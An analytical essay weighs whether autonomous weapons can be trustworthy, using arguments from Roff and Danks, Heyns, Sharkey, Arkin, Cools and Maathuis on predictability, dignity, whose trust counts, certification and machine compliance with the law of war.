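Heather Roff, a political theorist, and David Danks, a philosopher, come close to arguing that autonomous weapons cannot be trustworthy in principle in the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. They write that more autonomy "paradoxically" brings less trust, at least with near-future weapons, by which they mean machines that, unlike today's ship's guns, respond to changes around them and make their own plans.

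In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says the important feature of such systems is that the person who deploys them can't entirely predict how they will function. If unpredictability is part of the definition, then all autonomous weapons are unpredictable, but that conclusion doesn't cover a gun whose crew know what sets it off.

The best reply is that a machine can do a task by itself while people control the limits of the task. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the temperature of the room without ever switching the boiler on. The crew of gun A control it in much the same way, by setting its limits. A weapon isn't autonomous if a person chooses each target, but control over the limits may be enough for people to foresee and answer for the attacks of a weapon that chooses its own.

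Danks seems to accept this. He wants a person to look at the system and its surroundings and make a go/no-go decision before the mission starts. He prefers this to an off switch that works during the mission, because the enemy would try very hard to activate it.

This reply refutes the argument as stated, but a weaker version still holds. People delegate a task either because they are too slow or because they don't know enough to do it themselves. A's crew know that a fast object heading for the ship over open sea is almost certainly a missile, and they delegate only because they can't react in time. C's users don't know who in the town is a fighter and want C to identify the fighters. Limits on area and time can't make up for the missing judgement there, because that judgement is what the users delegated.

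McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control* describes a related difference between AI developers, who tend to talk about trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, and lawyers, who ask whether a responsible person can reliably guide it. The difference is worse when the weapon learns. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on trust in autonomous weapons, cites Roff and Danks's point that the better such a weapon adapts to its surroundings, the less its human teammates can recognise and use its data.

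### Meeting every criterion at once

1. A weapon is trustworthy only if it meets all the criteria together, in the conditions where armies use it.
2. In war, a change that helps a weapon meet one criterion often makes it fail another.
3. Jamming, speed and cost reward armies for giving up human control and records.
4. Therefore a weapon may meet each criterion in some test, but none will meet them all in war.

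Suppose an enemy jams the radio link on half of a drone's missions. If the drone turns back whenever it loses the link, its operator can call off any attack, but it completes at most half of its missions. If it carries on, it may complete all of them, but nobody can stop it on the half that are jammed. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that jamming can't stop the drone and that operators can always recall it only if the two claims applied to different flights.

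Speed and cost cause similar conflicts. The crew of a ship under missile attack has no time to check each target, and militaries won't fit an armoured recorder to a drone cheap enough to lose by the hundred.

In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, asked whether autonomous weapons could meet the combined legal requirements for an attack. He answered that they probably could in some cases, such as when a weapon is set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield, and not in others, such as when it has to tell a civilian with a large piece of metal in his hands from a fighter in plain clothes.

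That suggests restricting each weapon to places where the criteria don't conflict much. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* does this by type of weapon, permitting full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack objects and restricting it for lethal weapons and any that might seriously endanger peace. Heyns also relayed proposals to assign responsibility before a weapon is used, install recorders, and review the footage whenever a weapon kills someone, regardless of who.

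Restriction works for A, the ship's gun. It fires too fast for the crew to approve each shot, but they can still switch it off and the records stay on the ship, so at least one weapon can meet all the criteria together in war. Restriction works less well for the drone. An army that keeps to the safe setting can't use its drones when the enemy jams hardest, which is probably when it needs them most. If the manufacturer has built in the other setting, a frightened commander can select it from a menu.

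The argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about how armies will behave than as a proof about weapons. Governments can make the prediction less likely to come true by refusing to buy drones that have the other setting, although this will put them at a disadvantage against an enemy whose drones have it.

### Dignity and being killed by a machine's selection

The European guidelines of 2019 describe trustworthy AI as human-centred and base it on fundamental rights, including respect for human dignity. Some critics infer that a machine that chooses people to kill is simply the wrong kind of system:

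1. Trustworthy AI respects the dignity of the people it affects.
2. A machine that selects people to kill can't understand what a life is worth, and treats each person as an object that does or doesn't match a description.
3. Killing people in this way violates their dignity, even if every one of them is a lawful target.
4. Therefore a weapon that selects people can't be trustworthy AI.

Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to "data points", and writes in a report passage quoted by Common Dreams that the concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors. This objection doesn't apply to A or to weapon B, the radar-hunting munition, because their usual targets aren't people. It applies to C however accurate the software becomes.

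Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes two forms of the argument. One is about the rights of the person attacked, who can appeal to a soldier's humanity but not to a machine's. The other is about the duties of the people who kill, and holds that ending a life is justified only if it rests on someone's considered judgement. Peter Asaro thinks humanitarian law implicitly requires this judgement and that a death without it is arbitrary. Heyns similarly wrote that a human being has to take the decision and "internalize" the cost of each life. He called this an overriding consideration, arguing that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it.

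Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, gives the most direct reply to the dignity argument in a personal post on the ICRC's blog. She argues that if people have dignity because they can make their own choices, a missile or an air strike that kills them destroys that ability as thoroughly as an autonomous weapon does. If dignity is instead a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but so would dying of a virus. Pop recommends leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means. Lim (2019) adds in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

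Critics answer that somebody chose the missile's target. Landmines are a better comparison, since a mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone having considered that person. Heyns wrote that machines' lack of morality was among the reasons for banning landmines. But Rosert and Sauer (2019), who support a ban on autonomous weapons, write in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the campaign against mines succeeded by presenting them as indiscriminate weapons that can't tell a soldier from a civilian. The mine ban is therefore weak evidence that states care about dignity in this sense.

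Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity but aren't unique in this. She is more convinced by the objection that they can't reliably recognise civilians. Rosert and Sauer think it is a mistake to lead with that objection, because better software might one day overcome it and because it implies that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable as long as no civilian gets hurt.

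They also answer the objection that the dead are dead either way. They say the manner of death matters to the person dying, and even more to a society that kills without burdening anyone's conscience. *Crimes of Dispassion* makes a similar point about the users of these weapons, who may lose some of their moral restraint as killing becomes routine. Rosert and Sauer respond to the charge that dignity is vague by pointing out that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too. That is fair, although lawyers have at least worked out tests for those terms.

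They expect the argument to appeal to the public, citing polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. The polls, from 2013 and 2018, are evidence that people dislike the idea but don't establish that it is wrong.

The argument from the victim's rights is too broad. Nobody underneath a bomber at 10,000 metres can appeal to the crew's humanity, so if being unable to make that appeal violates dignity, most modern air warfare does too. The argument from the killer's duties is better because it distinguishes C from a missile. But it then becomes a demand for meaningful human control, and the dispute is again about how close to the attack a person has to make the decision.

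Dignity adds a reason why accuracy might not be enough, but how much weight it deserves is a separate question. Suppose soldiers in a campaign would kill 60 more civilians by mistake than machines would. Heyns's position implies that the army should still send the soldiers, and those 60 people would probably disagree. Robert Sparrow reaches a more guarded conclusion in *Robots and respect*. He finds the case that these weapons are "evil in themselves" weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

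### Trust in values and reliance on performance

Another reason to think that these weapons are the wrong kind of system concerns what trust requires. Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish thin trust from thick trust in *Trust but Verify* and in their slides.

Thin trust means expecting something to perform predictably and reliably in known conditions, which is all a soldier needs from a rifle. Thick trust means understanding why someone acts as they do, including their values and beliefs, well enough to expect sensible behaviour in a situation nobody has trained for. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training can't cover everything that happens in battle.

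A weapon that adapts to new situations is a poor fit for both. It isn't predictable enough for thin trust, and it has no human beliefs or reasons for a soldier to get to know. Roff and Danks conclude that the present ways of training soldiers and buying weapons offer no route to trusting such a machine. They suggest three changes:

- A specialist handler works with the machine, much as soldiers work with military dogs.
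- The machine trains with the whole unit, in boot camp or on missions where little is at stake.
- Armies develop and buy these weapons in a new way, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

They think all three may be necessary, so they aren't claiming that trust is impossible. The comparison with dogs is appealing, but a handler has years to learn one dog's habits, while a software update can in effect give an operator a different weapon overnight.

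Not everyone accepts that trust in a machine depends on its values. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, "without reference to intentionality or morality" on the machine's part. RUSI still thinks that good performance won't produce trust by itself, and that armies will also have to change their command structures, culture and leadership.

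The disagreement hardly matters for A, because thin trust is enough for a gun that follows simple rules over open sea. C meets unfamiliar situations in every street, so its record in familiar ones is a poor guide to how it will perform. Its users would need a substitute for thick trust, such as an accurate account of the criteria the software uses, but current explanation methods may not be able to provide that account.

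### Whose trust counts

All three of Roff and Danks's remedies would help soldiers, as would most of the research on the subject. Lushenko (2024) reports that American service members' trust in AI partners depends on the machines' technical specifications, how effective they seem, and regulatory oversight.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of British, American and Australian military documents, shows whose trust these armed forces want. Neither the British Army nor an Australian guide to ethical AI in defence lists civilians on the other side. The Army lists its personnel's trust in the machines, military regulators' trust in soldiers, and society's trust in the regulators. The Australian guide lists operators, commanders and support staff, and then the military, government and civilian population of a nation.

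Those civilians want something different from the weapon than the soldiers behind it do. If C can't tell whether a man is carrying a rifle or a pipe, the soldiers may want it to fire even though the man doesn't. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose work Sharkey summarises, thinks that if these weapons threaten anyone's dignity, they threaten that of civilians, who usually can't leave the war. He says that living under unpredictable machines might cause civilians dread severe enough to violate their dignity, though he says the same of remotely controlled missiles.

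Civilians bear much of the risk and get none of the protection, so their reasons for relying on a weapon should count at least as much as the soldiers'. This standard is demanding but achievable. Weapon A can meet it if its crew keep it switched off near air routes. Civilians underneath weapon C would need strong evidence, from someone other than the army that flies it, that it rarely mistakes people like them for fighters. Even enemy fighters can reasonably ask to rely on the weapon to stop when they surrender.

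### Certification as legitimation

1. Calling a weapon trustworthy makes soldiers, voters and allies readier to accept it.
2. The label covers how the weapon is built and tested, but not whom a government will use it against or why.
3. Therefore the label can spread the weapon without making its use any safer.
4. Therefore nobody should certify autonomous weapons as trustworthy.

*Trusting technology to wage war* provides the best evidence for this argument. It finds that military documents treat trust largely as a means of getting the technology adopted. An American strategy says that trust "enables rapid adoption", and a British report says the ministry must be ethical and "be seen to be ethical". The study argues that the focus on building trustworthy machines draws attention away from the political questions of where, against whom and for what purpose armies will use them. It draws on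 the political theorist Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethics has served to legitimise war and even to increase its violence.

Greater acceptance of autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths even if the weapons work well. Heyns warned that they might reduce the casualties in each conflict but still raise the total. If each war killed a third fewer people but governments fought twice as many wars, a third more people would die.

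The main reply is that certification can also keep weapons out of use. Crash tests probably make people more willing to buy cars, but they also force manufacturers to build safer ones, and cars would be on the road without the tests. Armies likewise already have autonomous weapons, and if nobody tests these against a standard, armies will use the bad ones along with the good ones. The evidence from documents is also limited, because it shows what officials hope trust will do for them but not how much the label changes anyone's behaviour.

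Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an accurate "trustworthy" label could have bad effects, not that autonomous weapons can't be trustworthy. Labeling a perfectly reliable gun could have the same effects. The argument belongs with the other three mainly because people who make the label their goal tend to stop asking how the weapons are used.

How much a certificate legitimises depends a great deal on its wording. A certificate that simply calls a weapon "trustworthy" would help a government justify using it in many settings, whereas one that allows a particular version to fire at missiles over open sea with a trained crew beside it would offer little justification for using it elsewhere. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, has a subtitle that poses the choice between meaningful human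 control and "meaningful human certification". A certificate would be much more dangerous as a substitute for control than as an addition to it, because nobody can certify in advance what will be happening in the street when the weapon arrives. A useful scheme would also have to fail some weapons, and one that has never failed any is probably just advertising.

### Arkin's case that machines could obey the law better

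The best-known opposing argument comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Soldiers commit crimes and make mistakes because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A machine is none of these things and doesn't need to protect its own life, so Arkin thinks robots could in time follow the law of war better than people do.

His design includes an "ethical governor", a program that compares each planned attack with rules that engineers have derived from humanitarian law and the mission's orders. It blocks any attack that the rules forbid.

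Heyns fairly stated the case for autonomous weapons, though he disagreed with its conclusion. A soldier who meets an unknown person in a doorway may shoot at once out of an instinct to survive, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the person fires first. If robots did comply with the laws of war better than soldiers did, there might even be a duty to use them, as some human rights groups have argued that armies with precise bombs should use them instead of less precise ones.

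This shows that the human standard isn't very high and that nothing in logic prevents a machine from beating it. It assumes a good deal more:

- **The weapon sees correctly.** A governor can only judge the situation that the sensors and software report. In the town of 10,000 people with a classifier that is right 95% of the time, a flawless governor would approve all 495 attacks on civilians, because each of them would look like a lawful attack on a fighter.
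- **Engineers can turn the law into rules.** Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, splits the problem of proportionality into an easy part and a hard part. Software might choose the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. Deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack near the school is much harder. Cools and Maathuis found that attempts to write such rules into software had mostly failed, and that no practical method exists for making this judgement.
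- **Obeying the law is enough.** Soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, and Heyns feared losing that.
- **The army wants to obey the law.** Soldiers may refuse an order to massacre a village. A robot won't refuse unless its owner has left the governor switched on.

Some of the claimed advantages of autonomous weapons don't depend on autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can also hold fire until someone shoots at it, because there is nobody inside to protect. Sharkey points out that sensors that improve battlefield awareness can send what they find to a human commander. To justify autonomy itself, Arkin's supporters have to show that a machine selects targets better than a person who has the same sensors and advice from the same software. There seems to be no public test of this.

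Governments have made similar claims. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said autonomy could protect civilians through munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated selection and engagement of targets, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. Most of these are plausible, but only automated selection and engagement clearly requires an autonomous weapon.

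In a strategy quoted in *Trusting technology to wage war*, the Australian navy expects trusted autonomous systems to increase accuracy and "minimize incidental harm to civilians". This is a forecast by a future user of the weapons. Accuracy spares civilians only if the navy has aimed at the right target.

### Trustworthiness as an engineering goal

In *Trust or Bust*, Kasper Cools of Belgium's Royal Military Academy and Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands treat trustworthiness as something that engineers, lawyers and commanders can build into autonomous weapons. They searched five databases for work published from 2013 to 2023 and found 10,354 studies. They kept 629 after reading the abstracts and analysed 45 in depth.

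They sorted their findings into five groups of challenges and five of opportunities. The challenges include unreliable interactions between a weapon's parts, people who trust the machine too much or too little, and the temptation to strike first with fast weapons that put no soldiers at risk. The opportunities include fewer casualties, faster decisions and less moral injury to soldiers.

The review covers the field well and shows how little the field has tested. More than half of the works in its table are position papers, and only seven propose or build something, such as a model of a drone's reliability under attack. The literature it summarises is contradictory on the question that matters most for C. The review lists as a challenge that AI is worse than humans at recognising objects, especially in complex surroundings, but lists as an opportunity that AI often detects objects better than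 humans do and will help weapons tell fighters from civilians. Either claim could be true of some tasks, but Cools and Maathuis don't say which tasks they mean.

Maathuis and Cools's later paper, *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), is more practical and matches risks with remedies. One remedy is to plan a drone's route around areas where the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, which makes the journey longer. Another is to detect an attempt to overload the drone's computer and switch to a secure mode. Others make the drone less vulnerable to false position signals or keep it working after a part fails.

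These measures would make drones substantially more robust, which is evidence against the view that the criteria are meaningless for weapons. But they mostly keep a drone flying, connected and under its owner's command. A drone with all of them can still misjudge the man with the pipe. Continuous retraining, which the paper also recommends, would improve performance but make earlier test results less relevant.

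Maathuis and Cools regard meaningful human control as a fundamental safety mechanism and look for ways to keep it "without compromising the operational advantages of autonomy". This is realistic for A, because the crew can supervise the gun and it still fires in time. For C, the main advantage of autonomy is that nobody has to look at each person before the drone attacks, so any control strong enough to protect those people would remove much of that advantage.
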